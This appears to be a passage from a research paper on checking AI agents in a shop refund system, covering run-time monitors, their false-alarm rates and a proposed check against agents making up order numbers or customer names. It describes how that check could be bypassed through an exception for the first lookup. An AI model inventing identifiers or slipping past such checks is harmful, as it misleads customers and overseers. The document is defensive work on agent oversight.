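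Checks at run time can test some of these inputs. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs against temporal rules. They say that enforcing rules about an agent's history requires trustworthy records of where data came from. Monitoring can also raise false alarms. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), general rules flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

Sah and colleagues propose to stop agents from making up identifiers by rejecting any identifier that did not appear in an earlier tool result. This would block an invented order number. But the first lookup in a conversation has to use a name and postcode that no tool has returned yet. If the check makes an exception for that lookup, it will also accept an invented name such as "John Doe". The software would also have to verify that the customer typed those details, and even then the customer could be typing someone else's.

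The shop can also compare its own records with the bank's every night. This would reveal a repeated payment or a refund missing from a restored database, whatever the cause, but only after the money has left. If the totals for an order disagree, the software can stop further refunds on that order, which prevents another overpayment. But if the software also leaves open requests unanswered until someone finds the cause, it breaks property D.
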